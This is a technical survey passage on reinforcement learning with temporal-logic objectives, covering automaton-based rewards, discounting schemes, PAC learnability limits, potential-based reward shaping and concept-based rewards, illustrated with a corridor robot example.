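The obvious reward is 1 whenever the automaton is in an accepting state, but this measures how often the visits happen rather than whether they continue forever. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) compares two policies. One reaches an accepting state every ten steps without fail. With probability 0.5, the other is in an accepting state at every step, and otherwise it fails. The first policy averages a reward of 0.1 per step and the second averages 0.5, although the first is twice as likely to satisfy the formula.

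An earlier translation, published by Sadigh and colleagues in 2014, had this problem and another one. They used Rabin automata, which are deterministic and have several pairs of "bad" and "good" sets. A Rabin automaton accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits the bad set finitely often and the good set infinitely often. They gave each pair its own reward function, with a penalty for the bad set and a positive reward for the good one. They claimed that if some policy satisfies the formula with certainty, maximising one of these reward functions, with suitable settings, produces such a policy.

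Hahn and colleagues found a counterexample with four cells in a square. A robot starts in one corner and must settle forever in either neighbouring cell without ever entering the opposite corner. It can rest or "go", which moves it to one of its two neighbouring cells at random. Going once and then resting always succeeds. But each reward function gives reward in only one of the two target cells, so a robot that lands in the other target moves on and risks entering the forbidden corner. If both directions are equally likely, the policy that maximises either reward function succeeds only two-thirds of the time.

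Their own method uses a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton. At each accepting step, the run ends with a small probability r and receives a single reward of 1; otherwise it continues. A run with infinitely many accepting steps is certain to receive the reward eventually, while a run with only k accepting steps receives it with probability 1 − (1 − r)^k, which approaches 0 as r does.

The reward can take a long time to arrive. With r = 0.01, the shuttling robot visits the charger an average of 100 times, over about 600 steps, before it receives the reward. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020) therefore reshape the reward in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* and show that the result is equivalent to a discounted reward with a biased discount.

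Discounting can replace the random ending of a run without changing the expected return. At each accepting step, the agent receives a reward of r and all later rewards are multiplied by 1 − r, instead of the run ending with probability r.

### A reward with two discount factors

Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, also discount the steps outside accepting states, but much less. Their scheme allows various pairs of discount factors. One choice uses a single small number r:

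- In an accepting state, the reward is r and the discount factor is 1 − r.
- In any other state, the reward is 0 and the discount factor is 1 − r².

A run that is always in accepting states earns

r + (1 − r)r + (1 − r)²r + … = r / (1 − (1 − r)) = 1.

For GF charger, the returns of four runs in the corridor are:

| Run | r = 0.1 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait at the charger forever | 1 | 1 | 1 |
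| Alternate between cells 3 and 4 | 0.917 | 0.990 | 0.999 |
| Shuttle between the coffee machine and the office | 0.694 | 0.953 | 0.995 |
| Wait at the charger for 100 steps, then leave for good | 1.000 | 0.634 | 0.095 |

As r approaches 0, the return approaches 1 for the three runs that satisfy the formula and 0 for the one that doesn't. A policy's expected return therefore approaches its probability of satisfying the formula. At r = 0.1, however, a stay of 100 steps gives almost the same return as an endless one.

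The two discount factors have to differ. If both were 1 − r, the return of the shuttling robot would approach 1/6, the fraction of time it spends at the charger. In general, the proof requires the discount factor outside accepting states, γ, to approach 1 faster than the factor inside them, γ_B, so that (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) approaches 0. Here the ratio is r²/r, or r.

Some discounting outside accepting states is also necessary for Q-learning. Suppose there is none and every entry in the table starts at 1. When the robot waits in cell 5, Q-learning replaces the entry for waiting with the best entry for cell 5, which is still 1. The robot could wait there forever without learning that waiting earns nothing. Any discount factor below 1 makes the entry shrink.

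Bozkurt and colleagues prove that in every finite environment there is a threshold beyond which the policy with the highest return also has the highest probability of satisfying the formula. The threshold depends on transition probabilities that the agent doesn't know. If the reliable policy in the earlier comparison starts in an accepting state, it earns 0.448 with r = 0.2 and 0.562 with r = 0.1, while the gamble earns 0.5 in both cases. So r = 0.1 is small enough here, but a policy with longer gaps between visits would need a smaller value. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* argues that methods with optimality guarantees are impractical because such parameters are hard to choose and because the methods need too many samples.

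In one test, a simulated robot in a grid of 20 cells had to keep checking on a baby and returning to its charger. If the baby woke up, the robot had to notify an adult instead. The automaton had 47 states, so the product had 940. The robot learned to follow the rules after 100,000 training episodes. The scheme can therefore work on a complicated formula, but the experiment didn't compare it with another method.

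### What finite experience can guarantee

For ordinary discounted rewards, some algorithms are "probably approximately correct" (PAC). The user chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, and with probability at least 1 − δ the algorithm finds a policy whose value is within ε of the best. The number of samples it needs depends only on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, so this guarantee holds for any transition probabilities.

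Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that an LTL formula allows such a guarantee if and only if it is finitary, meaning that for some fixed number H, the first H steps of any trace determine whether the trace satisfies it. "At the charger now and at the next step" is finitary, with H = 2. "Eventually reach the office" and "never enter cell 5" are not, because after any number of steps the robot might still reach the office or enter the cell for the first time.

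The proof uses pairs of environments that an agent can't tell apart in time. In the simplest pair, the agent starts in a room with two buttons and has to reach a good room eventually. In environment A, the left button takes it to the good room with probability p, and the right button takes it to a bad room with probability p. In environment B, the buttons are swapped. Otherwise, the agent stays in the first room and can try again. It can't leave the good room or the bad room, but during training it can start again.

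In each environment, always pressing the correct button reaches the good room with certainty, however small p is. But until a button works, the agent has no evidence about which environment it is in. The probability that no button works in N attempts is (1 − p)^N. In that case the agent can only guess, and in at least one of the two environments it will be wrong at least half the time. To keep the failure probability below δ in both environments, it therefore needs

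N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

With δ = 0.1, this is 16 attempts for p = 0.1, 1,609 for p = 0.001 and about 1.6 million for p = 0.000001. The environment has three states and two actions in every case, so a number of samples calculated only from its size cannot be enough for every p.

The same construction works for every formula that isn't finitary. Each has a repeating trace that, after any number of repetitions, can still continue in a way that changes whether the formula holds. For GF charger, the robot waits at the charger forever. This satisfies the formula, but however long the robot has waited, leaving for good would violate it. Yang and colleagues assign the labels of such traces to the rooms so that satisfying the formula requires the agent to find the correct button.

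They also ran several published algorithms, including those of Sadigh et al., Hahn et al. and Bozkurt et al., on the environments with two buttons. As p fell from 0.1 to 0.001, the algorithms needed more samples to find a nearly optimal policy with probability 0.9. They could still learn the task at each value of p, but a user who doesn't know p can't tell when an algorithm has trained enough.

### Ways around the theorem

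One response is to set a time limit. In an episode of 100 steps, every property of the finite trace is settled by step 100, so the theorem leaves open the possibility of a guarantee for each of the LTLf tasks in the corridor. The designer then has to choose a limit that leaves enough time for the task.

Another option is to assume something about the environment. If the agent knows that no possible transition has a probability below 0.01, the lower bound in the button example is 161 attempts for δ = 0.1. Yang and colleagues cite a 2014 algorithm by Brázdil and colleagues that gives a guarantee when the user supplies such a minimum. They also describe an algorithm that reports the best ε it can achieve within a time budget, but there is no guarantee if that ε is 1.

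A third response is to change the objective. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) proves that PAC learning is possible if, for every ε, there is some number of steps after which the rest of the run can change its score by at most ε. Discounted reward machines meet this condition, as do the scheme with two discount factors, for any fixed r, and a variant of LTL that Littman and colleagues proposed in 2017.

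These guarantees apply to the discounted objective, not the original formula. In the button example, suppose p is one in a million, reaching the good room gives a reward of 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. The best policy then has an expected return of only about 0.00001, so pressing the wrong button forever counts as nearly optimal even though it never satisfies the formula.

Making r smaller brings the discounted objective closer to the formula but makes it harder to learn. Outside accepting states, the scheme discounts by 1 − r² per step. With r = 0.01, the rest of the run can still change the return by more than 0.01 until about 46,000 such steps have passed. With r = 0.001, the number is about 4.6 million.

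The remaining option is to set no deadline for learning. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that an agent can learn an optimal policy for any ω-regular property in the limit. Its algorithm solves a series of discounted problems. In round k, the discount factor is 1 − 1/k, the tolerance is 1/k and the permitted failure probability is 1/k². The failure probabilities sum to less than 2, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. From some round onwards, every successful round produces an optimal policy. But the agent can't detect whether it has reached that round, so the result doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem.

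### Average reward

That algorithm needs a reward whose long-run average expresses the property. A policy's average reward is its expected total reward over T steps divided by T, in the limit as T grows. Unlike a discounted return, it gives no extra weight to early steps, so it might seem better suited to endless tasks.

The 2024 paper proves that per-state rewards are still not enough in general. Its example is a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. In the corridor, the equivalent task is to visit the coffee machine exactly once:

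¬coffee U (coffee ∧ X G ¬coffee).

Suppose some per-state reward made only successful policies optimal. After its single visit, a successful robot spends the rest of the run away from the coffee machine. Another robot could behave that way from the start and never fetch coffee. Both would have the same average reward, because a finite number of steps doesn't affect the average. The second robot would therefore also be optimal, which contradicts the assumption. This argument holds even if the designer knows all the transition probabilities.

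A reward machine solves the problem with three states, which track whether the robot has made no visits, one visit or more than one. It gives a reward of 1 per step while the visit count is one. A robot that visits exactly once gets an average reward of 1 per step, and any other robot gets an average of 0.

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* proves that such a machine exists for every ω-regular property. For GF charger, the general construction fixes a loop that visits the charger, and the machine gives a reward of 1 per step until the agent leaves that loop. Rewarding the agent for being anywhere from which it could still satisfy the property wouldn't work, because a robot that waits in cell 5 forever would also be rewarded.

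If the designer knows which transitions are possible, the machine needs only about as many states as the automaton. Otherwise the machine has to record every transition seen so far, because a new one can change which loops are available. The corridor has 19 possible moves, counting waits, so there are up to 2^19, or 524,288, possible sets of recorded moves. The machine also has to read the environment's states and the agent's actions, not just the labels.

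Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, consider a narrower class, absolute liveness properties, which stay true when any finite stretch of behaviour is added at the beginning. GF charger belongs to this class, but "exactly one visit to the coffee machine" does not. Their method works without prior knowledge of the transitions and converges in environments where the agent can get from any state to any other. In their experiments, it was more effective than methods based on discounting.

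### Do temporal tasks need temporal logic?

A common argument for temporal logic depends on further assumptions, both for its premise that per-state rewards can't express a task and for its conclusion that the designer therefore needs a temporal property.

The argument assumes a fixed state, but a designer can add information to the state, as with the coffee bit. In principle, this works for any property of the past, because the designer could make the whole history the state. But then no state would occur twice in a run, and the number of possible states would grow exponentially with the run's length.

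A compact memory reduces what the agent has to learn, but the agent must still learn what to do in each combination of environment state and memory, as with the 940 states in the baby task. Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate (2023), in *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance*, note that the size of a deterministic Rabin automaton, like that of a DFA, can be doubly exponential in the formula's length. They use a generalised Büchi automaton, which has several accepting sets, each of which an accepting run must visit infinitely often. For formulas with no "until" inside an "always", its size is at most singly exponential.

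A smaller automaton doesn't always provide all the memory a policy needs. Suppose the robot has to visit both the coffee machine and the office again and again. A generalised automaton can treat these as two accepting sets and record only the current label, but a deterministic policy needs more than that label to choose which way to go at cell 3.

The argument also assumes that per-state rewards fail because the state lacks history. In endless tasks, they can fail because of discounting instead. The task "eventually reach the office" needs no memory. Suppose one route takes 50 steps and always succeeds, while another takes two steps and succeeds half the time, with no second chance. With a reward of 1 on arrival and a discount factor of 0.9, the safe route has a return of about 0.006 and the risky one 0.45. A discount factor closer to 1 would reverse this, but for any fixed factor below 1,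 a long enough safe route would still have the lower return, and adding history to the state would not change that.

Conversely, some temporal properties need only a per-state reward in a particular environment. A reward of 1 for each step at the charger makes the corridor robot wait there forever, which satisfies GF charger. This reward is good enough if only the best policy matters, but it doesn't express the formula exactly, because visiting the charger every six steps also satisfies the formula and gets less reward.

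Finally, even when a per-state reward on the original state fails, the designer can write a reward machine by hand instead of a formula. If the reward fails because the state lacks the necessary history, the argument shows only that something must supply that memory.

### What LTL and reward machines can each express

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare 17 ways of specifying an objective by the rankings of policies each can produce. They consider whole rankings, not just which policies can be made optimal, because training often stops short of the best policy. They include only policies that depend on the environment's current state, possibly with randomisation. An LTL formula ranks these policies by their probability of satisfying it, and a reward machine ranks them by their expected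 discounted return.

LTL can express some rankings that reward machines can't, because a small change in a policy can make the probability of satisfying a formula jump. Suppose the robot leaves the charger with probability q at each step. The formula "always at the charger" is true with probability 1 if q is 0, and with probability 0 if q is positive. It therefore ranks the robot that never leaves above all the others, and ranks the others equally. The return from a reward machine changes continuously with q. If the return is the same for every positive q, it must also be the same when q is 0, so a reward machine that ranks the others equally can't rank the robot that never leaves above them.

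Reward machines, in turn, can express degrees of success that LTL can't. For example, suppose three robots go right from the charger and stop forever in cells 4, 5 and 6 respectively. A reward equal to the cell number ranks all three and doesn't need memory. An LTL formula is either true or false of each run, so at least two of the robots must tie. This limit applies only to a single formula, and a designer could get the same ranking by adding up the rewards for several formulas.

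Average reward can't distinguish policies that differ only in their early behaviour, while LTL and discounted per-state rewards can.

These results are compatible with the 2024 theorem that reward machines can translate every ω-regular property. That theorem uses average reward instead of discounting, and it only requires that every policy that maximises average reward also maximises the probability of satisfying the property. The two objectives may rank other policies differently.

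Some preferences are beyond both LTL and reward machines. A manager might want the robot to deliver coffee at least 95% of the time and not care about improvement beyond that. But LTL ranks a policy that succeeds 99% of the time above one that succeeds 96%. A reward machine can't express this threshold in general, because it scores each run separately and then averages the scores. Subramani and colleagues show that applying a function to the expected return, rather than to each run's return, can express such a preference. However, they suspect that the most expressive formalisms in their comparison are too hard to optimise in general.

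## Per-state reward shaping, and shaping derived from a formula

A reward can express a task exactly and still be hard to learn from, especially if it comes only at the end. Reward shaping adds rewards along the way. Rewards added by hand can change which policy is best, but potential-based shaping provably does not. Software can derive potential-based shaping from a reward machine or a formula.

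### Hand-made bonuses

An obvious bonus in the corridor is 1 for each arrival at the coffee machine, on top of the 1 for the delivery. With a discount of 0.9, shuttling between cells 0 and 1 then earns 4.26, as calculated earlier, while completing the errand earns only 1.24. Shuttling earns more because the robot gains 1 each time it enters cell 0 and loses nothing when it leaves. An agent that learns better will therefore shuttle more reliably.

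In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, shows the same problem in an example with a few states and no discounting, where each step gives a reward of −1 and the goal gives a reward of 100. With a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal, one step forward and one step back earn 2 − 1 = 1, so the agent can collect unlimited reward by repeating them and never reaching the goal. If each step back also carries an extra penalty of 3, the two steps earn 2 − 4 = −2, the same as without the bonus.

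### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds to the reward for each step

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted additions are

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

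The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does the term for every later state except the last. After T steps, the sum is therefore

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The agent can't influence Φ(s₀), because it is the potential of the starting state. If the other term vanishes, shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays the same. There are two cases:

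- In an endless run, the term shrinks to 0 if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded.
- In a run that ends, the designer sets the potential of every terminal state to 0. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this includes the last state of an episode that stops at a step limit.

Suppose the corridor robot can switch itself off, which ends the episode, and that the state Coffee still has a potential of 1 when the episode ends this way. A robot that fetches coffee and switches itself off at step 4 gains 0.9⁴, about 0.66, from shaping alone, which is more than the 0.43 it would get for delivering the coffee.

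The discount factor in the formula also matters. Suppose the shaping reward is Φ(s′) − Φ(s), without the discount factor, and Coffee has a potential of 2. A robot that keeps its coffee forever earns 2 × 0.81 = 1.62. Delivering the coffee earns 1 but loses 2 in potential, so a robot that delivers it at step 9 earns only 1.19 in total. With the correct formula, the robot receives a penalty of 0.2 for each step it keeps the coffee, and over an endless run these penalties cancel the gain from fetching it.

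Klassen's slides also give a proof from the Bellman equation, which defines the value Q*(s, a) of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards:

Q*(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q*(s′, a′)],

where the maximum is over the next action a′. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives the same equation with the shaped reward in place of r and Q* − Φ in place of Q*. So shaping lowers the value of every action in s by the same Φ(s), and the best action stays the best.

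Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward can make a suboptimal policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the environment. In the original corridor, a one-time bonus for the first coffee happens to be harmless. But in the version with a second coffee machine in cell 5, which misled HRM, a one-time bonus above about 2.8 makes the eight-step errand more rewarding than the four-step one. Potential-based shaping leaves the four-step errand best, whatever potential Coffee has.

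### A potential on the machine's state

In the product of environment and reward machine, the agent's state includes the machine's state, so the potential can depend on it. For the coffee errand, let No coffee have potential 0, Coffee 0.5 and Delivered 0. On the direct run, the additions are:

| Step | Change of machine state | Addition | After discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | stays in No coffee | 0 | 0 |
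| 3 | No coffee to Coffee | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 | 0.3645 |
| 4 | stays in Coffee | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.05 | −0.0365 |
| 5 | stays in Coffee | −0.05 | −0.0328 |
| 6 | stays in Coffee | −0.05 | −0.0295 |
| 7 | stays in Coffee | −0.05 | −0.0266 |
| 8 | stays in Coffee | −0.05 | −0.0239 |
| 9 | Coffee to Delivered | 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | −0.2152 |

The last column adds up to 0, so the return is still 0.43. A robot that shuttles between cells 0 and 1 gets the same 0.45 once, when it first fetches coffee, and then loses 0.05 at every step for ever. Its additions also cancel, so its return is 0. But a robot that moves at random now gets its first positive reward after 27 steps on average instead of 63, because it gets one when it reaches the coffee.

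Ng and colleagues had already used a potential that depends on progress through a sequence. In their task, as Klassen describes it, an agent in a grid had to collect four numbered flags in order and then go to a goal, and the state recorded how many flags it had. The potential was

Φ = −((5 − n − 0.5) / 5) t,

where n is the number of flags collected and t estimates how many steps the goal is away by the direct route. This treats the five stretches of the trip as equally long.

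### Computing the potential from an automaton

*Non-Markovian Rewards Expressed in LTL* (Camacho, Chen and colleagues, 2018) puts potentials on the states of automata built from LTLf formulas. In one example, a robot should make sure that a patient takes medication after lunch. The automaton's states have potential 0 before lunch, 50 after lunch and 100 once the patient has taken the medication. Since the last potential isn't 0, a special action at the end of the run subtracts the remaining potential.

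Several rules have been suggested for setting the potential of each automaton state automatically. One gives a higher potential to states that are fewer transitions away from acceptance. Another gives 0 to states from which the automaton can never accept and the same positive number to all others, which steers the agent away from irreversible mistakes.

Their experiments used planners rather than learning agents. In one problem, a student had to pass every course without taking any before its prerequisites, and was rewarded only for completing the whole programme. The shaping potential rose with each course passed and fell to 0 if the student violated a prerequisite. On the two largest versions, with four years of three or four courses each, five planners succeeded in 2 of 300 trials without shaping and in 299 of 300 with it.

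In a second problem, planners fought fires on a grid of nine cells and received a reward of 100 for each cell that never burned for more than two turns in a row. Doing nothing earned 263. A basic planner averaged 423 without shaping and 527 with it. Four stronger planners ran out of memory without shaping but averaged between 617 and 637 with it.

Toro Icarte and colleagues treat the reward machine as a small MDP, in which every transition is an action that always succeeds, and use the negative of each state's value as its potential. For the coffee errand with a discount of 0.9, Coffee is worth 1, because the next transition can earn the reward, and No coffee is worth 0.9, so their potentials are −1 and −0.9. Shaping then adds 0.09 to the reward for each step without coffee and 0.1 for each step with coffee. It improved tabular Q-learning and tabular CRM, but it made HRM worse and did not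 help in continuous environments.

If the labels are noisy, the agent may not know which state the machine is in. Parac and colleagues then average the states' potentials, weighting each by the agent's belief in that state. If the corridor robot assigns probability 0.8 to having coffee, its potential is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. When a better reading raises the probability to 1, the potential rises to 0.5.

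### What the automaton leaves out

A potential computed from the automaton alone does not reflect how hard each transition is in the environment. The automaton for the coffee errand, and therefore the potential, would be the same if the corridor had 700 cells.

This can make the potential misleading. Suppose the robot can also complete its task by visiting a storeroom 60 steps away. The starting state and Coffee are then each one transition from acceptance, the first via the storeroom and the second via the office. A rule that counts transitions gives both states the same potential, so fetching coffee earns no bonus, although the coffee errand takes only nine steps. The theorem still guarantees that the errand is the best policy, but shaping doesn't help the agent find it.

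The potential also stays constant between transitions, so once the robot has the coffee, it loses 0.05 per step whether it moves towards the office or away from it. *Distributed Control using Reinforcement Learning with Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping* (Zhang, Liu and Belta, 2022) addresses this for teams of robots by combining the automaton with robustness, which gives the robots feedback at every step. According to the paper, some earlier methods rewarded any departure from the current automaton state, even if it didn't lead towards satisfying the formula.

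The ideal potential is the optimal value of each product state, which depends on both the cell and the machine's state. In the corridor, a state k steps from delivery has the value 0.9^(k−1). Every step on the direct route then has a shaped reward of exactly 0, and every step in the wrong direction has a negative one. For example, moving right from the charger at the start has a shaped reward of about −0.08. But a designer who knew these values would already know the best policy, so in practice the potential has to be an estimate.

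Some recent methods estimate the potentials from other information. *RewardFlow* (2026) derives them from a graph of the transitions and successes that the agent has observed, instead of from a given automaton. The terms it adds to the reward leave out the discount factor, so the theorem of Ng and colleagues covers them only when there is no discounting. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) obtains potentials from a model that processes images and text, and keeps improving them during training.

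A potential that changes over time can still leave the best policy unchanged. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) explains that the reward added at each step must use the potential of s from when the agent left it and the potential of s′ from when the agent reached it. Many agents store old steps and learn from them again later. If the software recalculates only one of the two potentials for a stored step, the terms no longer cancel.

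### Advice for tasks without an end

The cancellation argument relies on discounting or on the episode ending. *Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Learning Tasks* (Jiang, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2020) extends shaping to agents that maximise average reward per step. Its formula serves as advice. A separate per-state reward defines the task, and the best policy may go against the advice.

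Their potential depends on the state and the action, and the addition is

F(s, a, s′) = Φ(s′, a*) − Φ(s, a),

where a* is the best action in s′ under the original reward. If the agent follows the optimal policy for n steps, the additions cancel except for one potential at each end. Divided by n, this remainder approaches 0, so the optimal policy's average reward stays the same.

Their theorem states that Q* − Φ solves the Bellman equation for the shaped reward. Because Φ can now differ between actions in the same state, the agent has to add Φ back to the learned values before choosing the action with the highest value. The agent also doesn't know a* in advance, so it uses its current best guess. The theorem doesn't prove that learning with these guesses will reach Q* − Φ.

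Jiang and colleagues turn the advice into a potential by building the product of the decision process and the formula's automaton, then finding every state-action pair from which the agent can guarantee that it never violates the formula. These pairs get a constant potential C, and all others get a lower one. The method accepts safety formulas, where any violation happens at a definite step, but the potential can be independent of history only for simple rules of the form "always p".

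They compared shaping with shielding, which blocks actions that go against the advice, and with a baseline of R-learning, a version of Q-learning for average reward.

The main experiment used a cleaning robot that could move up to three cells per step, with results averaged over 100 runs. One piece of advice was "always stay in the kitchen". When only the kitchen needed cleaning, shielding did well from the start, shaping soon caught up, and both far outperformed the baseline. When parts of the corridor also needed cleaning, the shielded robot never discovered them. The robot with shaping learned faster than the baseline at first and eventually cleaned the corridor too.

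The other piece of advice was "always keep the human in sight", because rubbish appeared where the human was. Shielding clearly beat shaping when this advice was good, since a single exploratory move could make the agent lose sight of the human. When the corridor also needed regular cleaning, the best policy was to stay there and let the human go, but the shield prevented this.

In the cart-pole experiment, the agent earned a reward while the pole was nearly upright and the cart was within 2.4 units of the centre. The baseline usually failed to keep the cart in this range. Advice to stay within 2.4 units greatly improved performance, whether applied through shaping or shielding. With the overly strict advice to stay within 2 units, shaping did better than shielding.

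The last experiment used a grid of 36 cells, where the agent earned 100 for reaching a target and then moved to a random cell. The advice was to go only down or right. The agent learned fastest with shielding until the experimenters added a wall that made the advice wrong in some places. With the wall, the shielded agent could not reach the best average reward. Shaping from the formula did about as well as a hand-made potential based on distance, and both beat the baseline even with the wall.

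In all three experiments, the advice was at least partly right. Jiang and colleagues left the study of deliberately harmful advice to future work. They also chose by hand how quickly the potential should fall outside the recommended region, so the formula did not completely determine the potential.

### When potential-based shaping helps

The theorem guarantees that shaping is safe, but not that it speeds up learning. *RECREG* (2026), a study of learning under safety constraints, based a potential on the shortest paths in an automaton. For one algorithm, this slightly destabilised learning and gave a suboptimal result, while an alternative, cycle-based shaping, reached the optimum.

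Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that a tabular Q-learning agent that receives the shaping rewards makes the same updates as one without them whose initial Q-values are higher by Φ(s). The agents' Q-values always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state, so the agents behave identically if they choose actions by comparing Q-values. According to *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025), the benefit of shaping for such agents depends on how optimistic the initial Q-values are compared with the potential.

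This suggests another explanation for Toro Icarte and colleagues' results with tables. They started every entry at 2, although no state in the coffee errand is worth more than 1. Their potentials of −0.9 and −1 had the same effect as lowering the starting entries to 1.1 and 1. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from more realistic starting values rather than guidance towards the coffee.

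Even the ideal potential can fail if the agent's action values start at the wrong level. Müller and Kudenko used the optimal values as the potential for an agent in a 25 by 25 grid. The agent quickly learned to reach the goal when its action values started at 0, but it had not converged after 100,000 steps when they started at 1 or −1. If the values start too high, even the best action turns out worse than its initial estimate, so the agent has to try every action repeatedly. If they start too low, a bad action can look better than the untried ones, and the agent keeps choosing it.

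Müller and Kudenko derive a condition from the first Q-learning update. If every entry starts at Q₀, trying an action raises its entry only if the shaped reward is greater than (1 − γ)Q₀. With the corridor's potential of 0.5, fetching coffee adds 0.45 to the reward. If the entries start at 0, the threshold is 0, so the entry for fetching coffee rises. If they started at 5, the threshold would be 0.5 and the entry would fall.

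They therefore add a constant, b/(γ − 1), to the potential of every non-terminal state, which raises the reward for each ordinary step by b. Setting b to (1 − γ)Q₀ minus the usual reward per step removes the mismatch without changing the starting values, which are hard to control in a neural network.

The drawback is an extra reward at the end of the episode. If each step gives a reward of −1, the entries start at 0 and γ is 0.95, then b is 1 and the constant is −20. Terminal states still have potential 0, so entering any of them adds 20 to the reward. In a grid with these settings, some runs learned the task quickly, but others kept returning to cells where an earlier episode had reached its step limit. This problem did not arise when only the goal gave a reward, and in that case the recommended b was the only one tested that led to the best policy within 250,000 steps.

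Discounting can also make the shaping reward negative when the potential rises only slightly. With γ = 0.9, a step from a potential of 0.5 to one of 0.55 adds 0.9 × 0.55 − 0.5 = −0.005, so the agent loses reward for making progress. Müller and Kudenko use 32^Φ in place of Φ. The same step then multiplies the potential by about 1.19, which is enough to outweigh the discount.

They also tested the constant b with neural networks, using ten training runs per setting. In Cart Pole, where each step earns a reward of 1, a potential for keeping the pole upright helped when b was 0 or negative, but performance stayed close to zero when b was positive. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to build up speed by rocking between two slopes, and each step gives a reward of −1. The potential was the car's speed. The agent solved the task reliably only with b = 0 or b = 1, and it learned the best policies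 with b = 1, which cancels the step penalty.

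## Rewards built on human-understandable concepts

Müller and Kudenko's Mountain Car experiment used the car's speed as the potential, which is a quantity people can easily understand. Concept-based methods build the whole shaping reward, and sometimes the whole reward, from such quantities, so a person can see why the agent received a reward at a given step. But someone has to choose the concepts and decide how to detect them and how much reward each should give.

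### What counts as a concept

Das, Chernova and Kim (2023), in *State2Explanation*, set three requirements for a concept that describes an agent's decisions:

- It should be grounded in human knowledge of the domain. "Higher Q-value" fails this test, but "capturing a queen" passes, and may be the reason why the Q-value is higher.
- It should relate to the goal, by helping or hindering the agent.
- It should be general, so that it applies to many states and actions. "Checkmate" passes, but a list of where every piece stands does not.

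"Knight in A4" meets the first and third requirements, since any chess player understands it and it is true in many positions. It fails the second because it is not connected with winning on its own. "King safety" meets all three. Whether a phrase relates to the goal depends on the task, so "at the office" is a concept for the coffee errand but not for the task of staying at the charger.

A robot chooses actions many times a second, so no single state and action amounts to a concept like "rotate wrist". Das and colleagues therefore allow a concept to describe a series of states and actions. Such a concept is temporally extended, so a reward can be both concept-based and temporally extended.

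Their definition does not cover a move that matters only because of a later one, such as advancing a pawn now to capture a rook two moves later. A temporal formula can express this kind of dependence.

*Relative Behavioral Attributes* (Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2022) uses both kinds of concept. The user of a household robot might ask for smaller steps at night, which the paper treats as a feature of one moment, or for softer movement, a feature of behaviour over many time steps. The software learns to measure softness from clips that the developers have ranked by softness, then learns a reward that takes the desired amount of each attribute as an input. With about 200 labelled clips, users could get the behaviour they wanted after about ten rounds of asking for more or less of an attribute. The usual method, in which users compare pairs of clips, needed hundreds of answers for each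 task.

One of their two methods gives each state a score for softness and adds up the scores over the clip. The order of the states does not affect the sum, so this method could not learn "coffee before office" unless each state included the history. *Guided by Stars* (2025) bases its concepts on signal temporal logic, which can express order, but uses them to classify time series rather than to reward an agent.

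### State2Explanation

Das and colleagues' system recognises concepts in an agent's moves and rewards the agent for them. Its core is a joint embedding model, which consists of two neural networks. One network turns the current and previous states into a short list of numbers. The other turns a sentence of explanation into a list of the same length, 16 numbers for the board game Connect 4 and 8 for Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. If d is the distance between the two lists, the training error is

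(d − y)²,

where y is 0 if the explanation fits the move and 1 if it doesn't. A pair at distance 0.2 has an error of 0.04 if it matches and 0.64 if it doesn't. Training therefore brings matching pairs together and moves the others about 1 apart.

While the agent learns to play, the system converts each of its moves into numbers, retrieves the explanation with the nearest list, and looks up a shaping value for the concepts in it. In Connect 4, a typical explanation is "Play column 4 because it provides center dominance". The values are:

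| Concept | Added reward |
|---|---|
| Wins the game | 10 |
| Blocks an opponent's win | 5 |
| Makes three in a row | 1 |
| Provides centre dominance | 1 |
| Makes three in a row, but the opponent has blocked the fourth | 0 |
| Neutral move | 0 |

The model determines when to give a reward but not how large it should be. Das and colleagues found the Connect 4 values by trial and error and took the Lunar Lander values from the game's existing reward function, which experts had written. The Connect 4 rewards are also not potential-based shaping. Two blocks earn as much as a win, so the best policy for the shaped reward may not win as soon as it can.

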